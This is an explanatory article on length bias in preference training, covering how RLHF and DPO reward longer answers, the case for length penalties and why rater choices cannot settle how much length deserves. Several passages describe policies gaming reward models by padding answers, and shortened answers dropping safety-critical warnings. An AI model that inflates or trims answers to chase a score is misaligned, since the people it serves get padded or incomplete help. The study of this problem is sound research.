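# Rewarding shorter answers in preference training, and the cost to helpfulness and harmlessness

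## How preference training works and where length enters

In preference training, developers collect judgements about which of two answers is better and adjust a language model to write more answers like the better ones. This stage comes after pretraining on large amounts of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers. Models tend to write longer answers after preference training, often longer than the task needs. Developers have responded by rewarding shorter answers, for example with a penalty that grows with every extra word.

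Preference data records which answer a rater chose, but not why. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that presented the InstructGPT models, includes a request for the capital of California among its sample prompts. Suppose one answer is "Sacramento." and another also names Sacramento but adds that the city is in the north of the state, that many people guess Los Angeles, and that the assistant would be glad to help with anything else. A rater who picks the longer answer may have found the extra facts useful, or may just have thought it took more effort. If raters pick the longer answer in thousands of such comparisons, a model fitted to their choices will reward length, whatever their reasons were.

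The two answers and the rater's choice make up a *preference pair*: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a dispreferred response y_l. Researchers measure length in *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. They call the model that writes the responses a *policy*, π. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, write the probability of a whole response as a product over its tokens:

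$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The logarithm of that probability is therefore a sum with one term per token, and longer responses have more terms.

### From choices to a reward

To turn choices into something a policy can maximise, researchers usually assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the odds of a rater preferring one response to another depend only on the gap between their rewards. This is the Bradley-Terry model:

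$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has about an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities.

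Real raters don't quite fit this model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference methods, points out that people can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that annotators differ in what they want. It cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal the types of annotator behind them. Annotators are likely to differ over length. If half of them want the bare "Sacramento" and half want the paragraph, a Bradley-Terry fit gives the two answers nearly equal rewards, which matches neither group's preference.

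A *reward model* learns these scores from preference pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started from a language model that could already summarise, added a new output layer that returns a single number, and trained it to minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. This loss is small when the human's choice scores well above the other response. The score covers the whole summary at once, so it gives no indication of which sentence earned the credit and which was padding.

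Developers then train the policy to earn high scores. They also hold it close to the *reference policy*, π_ref, which is the model from which preference training starts. The usual objective is expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

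The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio π/π_ref. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. Stiennon and colleagues include the term to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and from writing text unlike the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. They optimised the objective with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

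### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution. For a fixed prompt, a little algebra rewrites it as

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \text{where}\quad \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

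and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x,y)/β} over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Since Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, the best policy is π* itself. It is the reference policy reweighted, with more probability on high-reward responses and less on low-reward ones.

That formula is of little direct use, because estimating Z(x) is very expensive. But one can turn it around and solve for the reward:

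$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. Write π_θ for the model in training, and s_θ(x, y) for beta times the log of the ratio π_θ(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The DPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

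This loss has the same form as the reward-model loss, with s_θ in place of the reward model's score. s_θ is called the *implicit reward*, and it is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. At the first step π_θ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and all pairs have equal weight in the gradient. After that, the pairs whose rejected response has the higher implicit reward get the most weight.

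Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO's derivation assumes the optimal policy, so the KL constraint holds at that optimum but does not restrain the model during training. They think this is why DPO overfits more easily than PPO.

DPO in this form learns from a fixed set of pairs, while online methods have the model write new answers during training and score those. One online method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which was introduced in DeepSeek's DeepSeekMath paper, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model samples a group of answers to each prompt, and a reward model or an automatic checker scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, so four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the above-average answers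 more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The group mean replaces the separate value estimate that PPO needs. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) notes that this comparison within a group suits reward models well, since they also learn by comparing answers to the same question.

### What the raters were asked

The meanings of "helpful" and "harmless" depend on the instructions given to raters, which vary considerably. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers use their own sense of the words. For helpfulness, a worker asked the model for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, the worker tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* reply, so training treated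 the other reply as the preferred one. The workers and Anthropic's own researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's labellers written definitions of helpful and harmless outputs. A helpful output follows the user's intention and helps solve the task, and one example of helpful behaviour is not giving "overly long or rambling answers". By that standard, the paragraph about Sacramento ought to lose. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people and no damage to property, the environment or important institutions. These definitions come from the instructions for the final evaluations, in which labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, whereas they had put helpfulness first when labelling the training data.

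The two qualities also conflict. For example, a flat refusal is safe but unhelpful. Bai and colleagues found that preference models (their term for reward models) trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other. Because Anthropic collected the two kinds of data separately, developers can train on either alone. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, starts from models trained only on the helpfulness data.

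Three datasets recur in research on length:

- Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) are the data just described, with about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.
- Reddit TL;DR, from Stiennon and colleagues, has 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers kept only posts whose human-written summary ran to between 24 and 48 tokens, precisely to limit the effect of length on judgements of quality.
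- UltraFeedback, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, assembled without human raters, has 63,967 prompts with four responses each, drawn from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

UltraFeedback has no score for harmlessness, so testing a brevity method on it alone doesn't show how the method affects harmlessness. UltraFeedback's responses are also long, averaging 305 tokens, compared with 95 in Anthropic's helpfulness data when counted the same way.

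GPT-4 serves there as an *LLM judge*, a language model that picks the better of two responses or scores a single response. The judge follows a written prompt. The prompts in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) are typical. One describes the judge as an expert rater of harmful responses and instructs it to answer yes or no to whether a response is harmful. Another instructs it to choose which of two answers to a Reddit question readers would be more likely to upvote. Neither prompt mentions length.

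### Where length gets in

Length first enters preference training through the labels. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) warns that raters who care more about information than concision will systematically prefer longer summaries. OpenAI therefore told raters to treat each summary's length as a budget and judge which summary used its budget better. With this instruction, it found no significant effect of length on quality. Most datasets carry no such instruction. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured the responses in HH and found a mean of 79.6 tokens for preferred responses and 75.7 for dispreferred ones. In TL;DR, the means are 37.9 and 35.2. These gaps are small, about 5% and 8%, and the averages don't show whether raters liked the length itself or what the extra words contained.

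A reward model can then give length more weight than it had in the labels. Bai and colleagues describe an example that their preference models got badly wrong. Someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the writer admits not knowing and suggests a web search. The other reply confidently explains the Electoral College in two paragraphs, but gives the wrong number of electors and the wrong number needed to win. The preference models scored the second reply much higher. This is limited evidence about length, because the long reply also tries to answer the question and the short one doesn't, and because people wrote both replies, whereas the preference models had been trained only on text from language models. Still, a confident, well-written long answer can evidently score higher than its content deserves.

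Length also enters through the loss function. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Suppose training makes every token of a response 1% more likely than it was under the reference policy. The log ratio is then about 0.5 for a 50-token response and about 2 for a 200-token one, so the same change per token yields four times the implicit reward. In the version of GRPO that *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) sets out, the loss divides each answer's total by its number of tokens. A bad answer of 400 tokens therefore gets a quarter of the downward push per token that an equally bad answer of 100 tokens gets. Among good answers, the same division favours shorter ones. Something in the training evidently amplifies the small length differences in the data, because Park and colleagues found that ordinary DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as those they had learned from.

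The last place length can enter is the judge that scores the finished model. Park and colleagues cite work from 2023 that used GPT-4 to compare 13-billion-parameter models with an older OpenAI model. Win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in the models' answers. This correlation does not isolate the effect of length, since the better models' answers may have contained more information. Still, when answers have also grown longer, a rising win rate from such a judge is poor evidence that they have improved. The problem is worse if the same judge also labelled the training data, as with UltraFeedback.

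## Length bias and a real preference for longer answers

Raters of the Anthropic dialogues and of TL;DR chose slightly longer answers on average. They may have been biased towards length, or they may have wanted what the extra words contained. A developer who penalises length assumes the raters mostly didn't want that extra content. Evaluating this assumption requires a definition of length bias that excludes cases where the longer answer is better.

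### What counts as length bias

*Length bias* is credit that a response gets for its length beyond what the length adds to its quality. Write q(x, y) for the quality of response y to prompt x, meaning how well it serves the person who asked. Quality already includes whatever the length does for that person. A missing step makes an answer worse, and so does a page of filler around the one useful line. Now suppose a rater, a reward model or an LLM judge scores responses by

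$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

where |y| is the length in tokens. If b is the same at every length, there is no length bias, however often the longer answer wins. If b rises with length, the longer of two equally good answers scores higher, and a long answer can beat a slightly better short one. If b falls with length, the bias favours short answers.

The definition of length bias needs a standard of quality independent of the rater's choice, because if the better answer is simply the one the rater picked, no rater can be biased.

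People may want detail, in which case longer answers win on quality. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares people's stated priorities for AI responses with what they reward. In practice, length carried more weight than any other feature, although the survey of priorities never mentioned it. In their own words, 24% of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed answer, and 7% for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight. That pattern would be unexpected if length swayed people without their noticing, so at least part of the preference looks real, though asking for more detail isn't the same as asking for more words.

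Longer answers can also win when nobody favors length itself, because good answers often contain more. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six LLM judges graded answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher with every judge, with median rank correlations between 0.60 and 0.74. The better answers covered more criteria and used more words to do so. Length bias could produce the same pattern, but the answers came from two model families whose average scores were almost equal (0.868 for the wordier and 0.875 for the terser), although one wrote about 2.3 times as much as the other. This comparison doesn't rule out length bias, since a length bonus could have made up for weaker content in the wordier answers. However, the terse answer sheets covered the whole range of scores, from 0.790 to 0.934, even though their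 lengths hardly differed.

Unlike a real preference for longer answers, a rater's shortcut causes length bias. A rater who wants the better answer but is in a hurry may guess that the longer one is more thorough instead of reading both closely. The guess will often be right as long as length and quality go together in the answers being compared. But a padded answer gets the same credit as a full one, and models can easily produce padding. So even if the shortcut does little harm in the preference data, it can do a lot once a policy trains on that data.

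### A yes-or-no question, a proof and a caveat

"No" fully answers the question "Is 91 a prime number?", but the longer answer "No, it is 7 × 13" is better because the reader can check it. A third answer that goes on to define prime numbers and list all those below 100 is probably worse, unless the person asking is just learning about them. So a rater who prefers the second answer to the first has shown no length bias, but one who prefers the third to the second very likely has.

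The annotation guidelines of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human preferences, define verbosity relative to the prompt. A "yes" to a yes-or-no question counts as succinct, and two responses of equal length can get different ratings if their prompts call for different lengths. But annotators mark a response as verbose whether its length comes from repetition or from "rich and insightful detail", so the rating measures length relative to expectations and doesn't measure whether the extra length was worthwhile.

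If someone asks for a proof that there are infinitely many primes, the sentence "There is no largest prime" fails because it leaves out the steps they asked for. Once the proof is complete, this reason for a longer answer no longer applies. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) paired correct answers to mathematics and reasoning questions, one succinct and the other with backtracking, where the model changes its approach partway through. The choices strongly favoured the shorter answers, but the answers also differed in backtracking, so the preference can't be attributed to length alone.

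Medical answers are a harder case. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. "Yes, follow the dose on the packet" is enough for most people, but it could seriously harm someone who has a stomach ulcer or takes blood thinners. A one-sentence warning would make the answer perhaps twice as long, and a healthy rater might see it as clutter, even though it is the most valuable part for someone at risk.

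Models leave out some important content when they write less. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared answers from models told that the user prefers short answers with answers from the same models without that cue. With the cue, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84. The share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70%, and the share of optional items fell from 45% to 23%. DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 89% of the critical items, down from 96%, and 37% of the optional ones, down from 61%. Both models cut more of the optional items, but they also cut critical ones. Across all the models, the cue raised the rate of missed critical items by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 points when comparing answers of the same length, so most of the loss was associated with the shortening. A rater who preferred the longer answers here would often have been right, because those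 answers tended to keep more of the critical items.

### The argument for penalising length

Written out as premises, the usual case for a length penalty is:

1. Preferred answers are longer than dispreferred ones.
2. The extra length does not make them better.
3. Training will copy the preference for length.
4. So length should cost reward.

### Are preferred answers longer?

On average they are, though often not by much. The medians and standard deviations that Park and colleagues report help to put the small gaps between the means in proportion (all figures are in tokens):

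| Dataset | Responses | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues (HH) | Preferred | 79.6 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| Anthropic dialogues (HH) | Dispreferred | 75.7 | 51.0 | 73.3 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Preferred | 37.9 | 36.0 | 13.9 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Dispreferred | 35.2 | 34.0 | 13.4 |

The gap is about a twentieth of a standard deviation in the Anthropic dialogues and about a fifth in TL;DR. Two answers to the same kind of request routinely differ by far more.

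*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer won in three datasets about helpfulness. In WebGPT, where people compared long answers to open questions, it won 55.7% of the time. In Stack, which uses upvotes on technical questions from StackExchange, it won 59.6% of the time. In RLCD, where a language model wrote both answers and was told to make one of them worse, it won 63.1% of the time.

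The preference is stronger in MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each of 10,461 comparisons. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) excluded ties and examined the judgments where one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, which made up 59% of the remainder. The longer answer won 73% of these judgments, and about 74% when the ratio was at least 3, so annotators don't seem to give much more credit to an answer three times as long than to one 1.5 times as long.

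The mathematics answers above are one exception. Another is a reward model that Singhal and colleagues trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data, whose scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. The first premise is true of general helpfulness data and should be limited to it.

### Does the extra length make them better?

Most of the argument for rewarding shorter answers rests on the premise that judges favour length itself. This premise is the hardest to test because longer answers usually differ from shorter ones in content too. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested LLM judges on 50 pairs in which one response expanded on the other without adding facts. As a check, it also used pairs in which the longer response was more complete. A judge that scores only quality should prefer the complete responses and show no preference for the expansions, or slightly disfavour them. Three judge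 models, labelled Pro, Llama and Flash, preferred the complete responses 100%, 88% and 100% of the time. They also favoured the expansions, with scores of +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24 on a measure where zero means no preference. This is fairly direct evidence of length bias, although readers may sometimes find elaboration useful even without new facts.

The recent study of human raters most relevant to human preference data seems to be *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by the instructions in the prompt. Fifty-one practising lawyers compared the answers in pairs and picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. The higher-level answers were also longer, so the researchers regenerated the lower-quality answers to reverse which side was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs.

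Reversing which answer is longer can separate the effect of length from that of everything else. In an invented example, the better answer wins 70% of the time when it is longer and 44% when it is shorter, which is 20 points above chance and 6 points below. If being longer helps the better answer as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half the 26-point gap between the two results. That is 13 points, or 65% of the original 20-point advantage, and everything else accounts for the other 7. Yang and colleagues estimate length's actual share at about 66%, under the same assumption.

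They are right not to call this length bias, because good legal work often consists of edge cases and careful distinctions, which take space. A longer regenerated answer may also contain more legal content, so the reversal didn't hold content fixed. The estimate shows that about two thirds of the lawyers' preference was associated with length, but it doesn't show how much of that preference was justified because the longer answers were better.

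In medicine, there is evidence that longer answers sometimes don't deserve to be preferred. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) studied pairwise comparisons of answers to clinical cases and found that the winning answers were systematically longer. Winning was also negatively associated with the criteria most relevant to safety, so the extra words evidently weren't, in general, safety warnings.

So the second premise is true of only some of the extra length, and how much depends on the prompt and on who is judging. Even *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a correction for length bias, leaves open whether human preferences are really independent of length and notes that some users explicitly ask for longer answers.

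### Does training copy the preference?

The classic evidence comes from Singhal and colleagues, who were working when most RLHF researchers dismissed growing length as an artefact of PPO. Starting from models based on LLaMA-7B, an open model that is small by today's standards, they trained a reward model and then a policy on each of their three datasets. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared each policy's answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model it started from.

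| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward-model score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

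To measure how much of the reward gain was not due to length, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards before and after PPO within each bucket. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly better after training, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

They then threw the reward model away and replaced it with a reward made of length alone:

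$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, where L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. It contains no information about what a good answer is, yet policies trained on it did about as well against the starting model as policies trained on human or synthetic preferences.

The experiment doesn't establish that RLHF brought no real improvement, so it doesn't prove the second premise. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators may have had a length bias of their own, but such a bias can't explain all the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained with the length-only reward wrote 118 tokens on average and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers sampled without this training averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. When the researchers removed the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and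 RLCD grew even longer, and their win rates fell to 53% and 51% respectively. They hypothesize that the penalty prevents repetitive filler, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

Their sample answers show both outcomes. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave one sentence about muscle memory, but after PPO it wrote a long paragraph that ended by calling it a matter of "choice and comfort". Asked which mixture a magnet would separate, the starting model picked paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO it correctly picked iron and aluminium nails, then explained at length why the other options were wrong. Some of these 2023 models wrote answers so short that longer ones may well have been better.

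The study is more convincing on the third premise itself. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently the reward models separated the two answers in each training pair. Confidence stayed close to zero for most pairs, so the models had learned little from them. The confident predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, including most of the wrong ones. This helps explain how a 55.7% to 44.3% lead for longer answers in the labels could become a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward. Balancing the length differences in the data lowered the correlation to −0.09 on Stack but only to 0.62 on RLCD.

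*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on short and long versions of correct answers and found a length-related bias in every one, though not always towards longer answers. Several recent models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for verbosity, penalised long answers and could score a concise wrong answer above a correct one. Training also doesn't reproduce all preferences equally. In MultiPref, annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, but Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO on the same judgments made answers much longer and barely changed how often they used Markdown.

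### From the premises to a penalty

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would also require the penalty to remove the undeserved credit without removing much else. A fixed penalty per token applies to the warning about ulcers just as it does to the list of primes. In terms of the definition, the penalty should cancel b and leave q unchanged. If it is larger than b, it creates a bias toward short answers, as seems to have happened with some of the newer reward models.

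Early results with length penalties were mixed. When Singhal and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, training failed to converge on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty cut answers from 94 tokens to 72, and the policy won 44% of comparisons with standard PPO. Balancing the preference data on Stack reduced answers to 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the starting model, and that policy won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO. The simulated annotators probably favored longer answers, which makes the 57% win rate more impressive.

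A developer therefore needs to know how large b is, but cannot estimate it from the preference data, no matter how many raters or comparisons there are.

### What the raters' choices cannot settle

Ferrara and colleagues prove this in a model close to the definition above. Each response has a reward r, which all raters share. Rater k adds a personal bias θ_k to any response that has a certain attribute, here that of being markedly longer than its rival. Write δ = 1 for a response with the attribute and δ = 0 for one without. Rater k then prefers y_1 to y_2 with probability

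$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big)$$

Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, compare a long and a short answer that are equally good apart from their length. If each picks the long answer 73% of the time, the log-odds of that choice are 1 for both. Length could be worth one point of reward with neither rater biased, or it could be worth nothing with each rater biased by one point toward the long answer. Their choices are equally likely in either case.

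It doesn't help if the raters differ. Suppose Ana picks the long answer 88% of the time (log-odds of 2) and Ben 73% (log-odds of 1). All of these explanations fit:

| Reward for length | Ana's bias | Ben's bias | Ana's log-odds | Ben's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, both raters are biased toward length. In the last row, length deserves two points, so Ana is unbiased and Ben gives long answers too little credit.

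More comparisons don't help either. In another pair, where the content of the long answer is one point worse, Ana's log-odds fall to 1 and Ben's to 0 in every row of the table. In general, adding any number c to the reward of every long response and subtracting c from every rater's bias leaves the log-odds unchanged, because the first change adds c(δ_1 − δ_2) and the second subtracts the same amount.

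The theorem also rules out any other ambiguity in the biases, provided shared comparisons link all the raters. If Ana and Ben judged the same long and short answer, the gap in reward between those answers is the same for both, so any change in that gap must be offset by an equal change in each of their biases. If Ben shares another such pair with a third rater, that rater's bias must change by the same amount, and so on through the pool. The data therefore determine the differences between raters, such as Ana's bias toward length being one point greater than Ben's in every row, but not the average bias. The average matters for the trained model because it has no information about which rater will judge its answer.

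The choice of c strongly affects that model, even though the data are the same for any c. Moving c from the raters' biases into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of a long response over its shorter counterpart by e^{c/β}. With β = 0.1, moving a tenth of a point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

The result assumes that each rater has one fixed bias. Suppose raters favour longer proofs by two points and longer answers to yes-or-no questions by half a point. The model then attributes the 1.5-point difference to reward, and leaves unknown only how much of the remaining preference is bias. That seems reasonable for proofs, but if raters rely on length more when an answer is hard to check, their bias varies by prompt, and even the difference could be partly bias.

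Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the choice of c is normative, because the developer has to decide how much of the shared preference to count as quality. In their own training method they count it as bias, measured from the reference policy, so the trained model should keep roughly the reference policy's length. They also consider aiming for a stated target, which works for some attributes. For example, if a model signs its answers with a made-up name, a natural target is half women's names and half men's. Length has no such target, because a longer answer is sometimes better, and they think the reference policy is the only sensible starting point for length. But they also describe the reference policy's rate of an attribute as an accident of pretraining. Keeping its length is a convenient default that nobody has shown to be right.

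### Evidence from outside the choices

It is fair to call the decision normative when the raters' choices are the only evidence, but other evidence can make part of it an empirical question. Ferrara and colleagues suggest collecting a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased. Suppose Cleo is such an annotator and picks the long answer 62% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.5. We can then conclude that length is worth 0.5, Ana's bias is 1.5 and Ben's is 0.5, which we couldn't establish from any number of raters whose biases are unknown.

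It is hard to know whether Cleo is unbiased, because expertise doesn't guarantee it. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study had a median of ten years' experience, and most of their preference for the better answers was still associated with length. Lawyers from the same group also scored answers against rubrics written by legal experts, which took a median of 4.7 minutes per answer, compared with 1.9 minutes for a direct comparison. The higher-level answer scored better on the rubrics only 54% of the time. That isn't necessarily a failure of the rubrics, because the higher-level answers were also longer, and part of the direct comparisons' apparent accuracy may have come from length.

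Developers can measure task outcomes instead of relying on a rater's judgment. They can check whether a student who read the short proof can reproduce it, or whether a patient who read the short answer about ibuprofen knows when not to take it. If readers of the longer version do no better, there is little reason to reward its extra words. However, these outcomes don't account for everything, including the reader's time and patience.

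Controlled rewrites come closest to the definition. The expansion pairs in *Judging the Judges* would work just as well with human raters, and the share who prefer the padded version would give a fairly direct estimate of b. However, that estimate would cover only the kind of padding in the rewrites, and would help little with a real long answer that mixes filler with one sentence that somebody needs.

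*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that participants' requests for shorter or longer answers helped predict how much weight they gave to length, while the priorities they stated in the survey added nothing detectable. A developer who wants to know whether a user's preference for long answers is real could start by checking whether that user ever asks for longer ones. Some participants asked for longer answers and others for shorter ones, so no single value of length would suit them all.

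## Why DPO writes longer than its data, and losses that correct for it

DPO models write answers twice as long as those in their training data, and the data's slight preference for longer answers doesn't explain the difference. Park and colleagues blame the implicit reward, which they think generalises badly to answers unlike the training data. Other researchers blame the loss itself, because it sums over tokens, which may favour longer answers.

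### The implicit reward outside the training data

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on the dialogues and on TL;DR, with beta set to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.05, and sampled 256 answers from each model. Many of these answers had lengths that were rare in the data. The models trained with a smaller beta, which lets them move further from the reference policy, wrote longer answers. But that distance doesn't fully explain the length, because KL divergence, which measures it, was only weakly correlated with average length across the models.

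With a beta of 0.1 on the dialogues, answers grew to almost twice the length of the starting model's within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising for the rest of the two passes. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO learns length first and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers.

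To look for the cause, they compared the implicit reward with answer length. The two were hardly related on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward on answers the trained models wrote. They conclude that a reward that depends little on length in its training data can still rise strongly with length on other answers.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The implicit reward is calculated from the trained model's own probabilities, so if training has made long answers more likely, the implicit reward will favour them by definition. Some of the correlation is also automatic. When the model samples its own next token, the expected log ratio for that token is

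$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \ge 0$$

Each extra token therefore tends to raise the implicit reward of an answer the model wrote itself, whatever the model has learned about length. For answers from a dataset, the expected log ratio can be negative. The 30% to 46% range even includes models trained with a length penalty that kept their answers much shorter. Repeating the regression with the mean log ratio per token would remove this automatic effect of length.

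A developer who checks the implicit reward only on the preference data may miss a length problem in the model.

### The sum over tokens

DPO's implicit reward is beta times the sum of ℓ_t over the answer, where ℓ_t is the log ratio of token t. If one answer has 300 tokens with an average log ratio of 0.02 and another has 100 tokens with an average of 0.04, the sums are 6 and 4. The long answer therefore ranks first under DPO's reward, though the short answer would rank first by the mean.

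Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that this sum makes DPO verbose. If the preferred answer is much longer than the other, they say, the sum overestimates its reward and the pair contributes more to training. If the preferred answer is shorter, the pair contributes less. The gradient of the loss for a single pair only partly supports this:

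$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad \Delta = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$$

The factor σ(−Δ) is evidence against the argument. With a beta of 0.1, the implicit rewards in the example are 0.6 and 0.4. If the long answer is preferred, Δ is 0.2 and the factor is 0.45. If the short answer is preferred, Δ is −0.2 and the factor is 0.55, so that pair gets slightly more weight. The bracket, however, supports the argument because it contains one term per token. A preferred answer of 300 tokens has three times as many terms raising token probabilities as one of 100 tokens, and every token before the end marker is also a choice to keep writing.

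But a long dispreferred answer brings just as many downward pushes, so the two might be expected to cancel out. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest they don't because making a long dispreferred answer less likely doesn't necessarily make the short preferred one more likely. The probability can go to any other answer, including other long ones.

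They also offer a derivation. If one differentiates the DPO loss with respect to the two answers' probabilities, the sizes of the derivatives have the ratio

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

Liu and colleagues' ratio proves less than they claim. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the two *log*-probabilities are equal and opposite whatever the answers' lengths, as the gradient above shows. The ratio makes the loss appear most sensitive to the longer answer because longer answers usually have far lower probabilities, and a given change in log-probability is a much smaller absolute change in probability for an unlikely answer.

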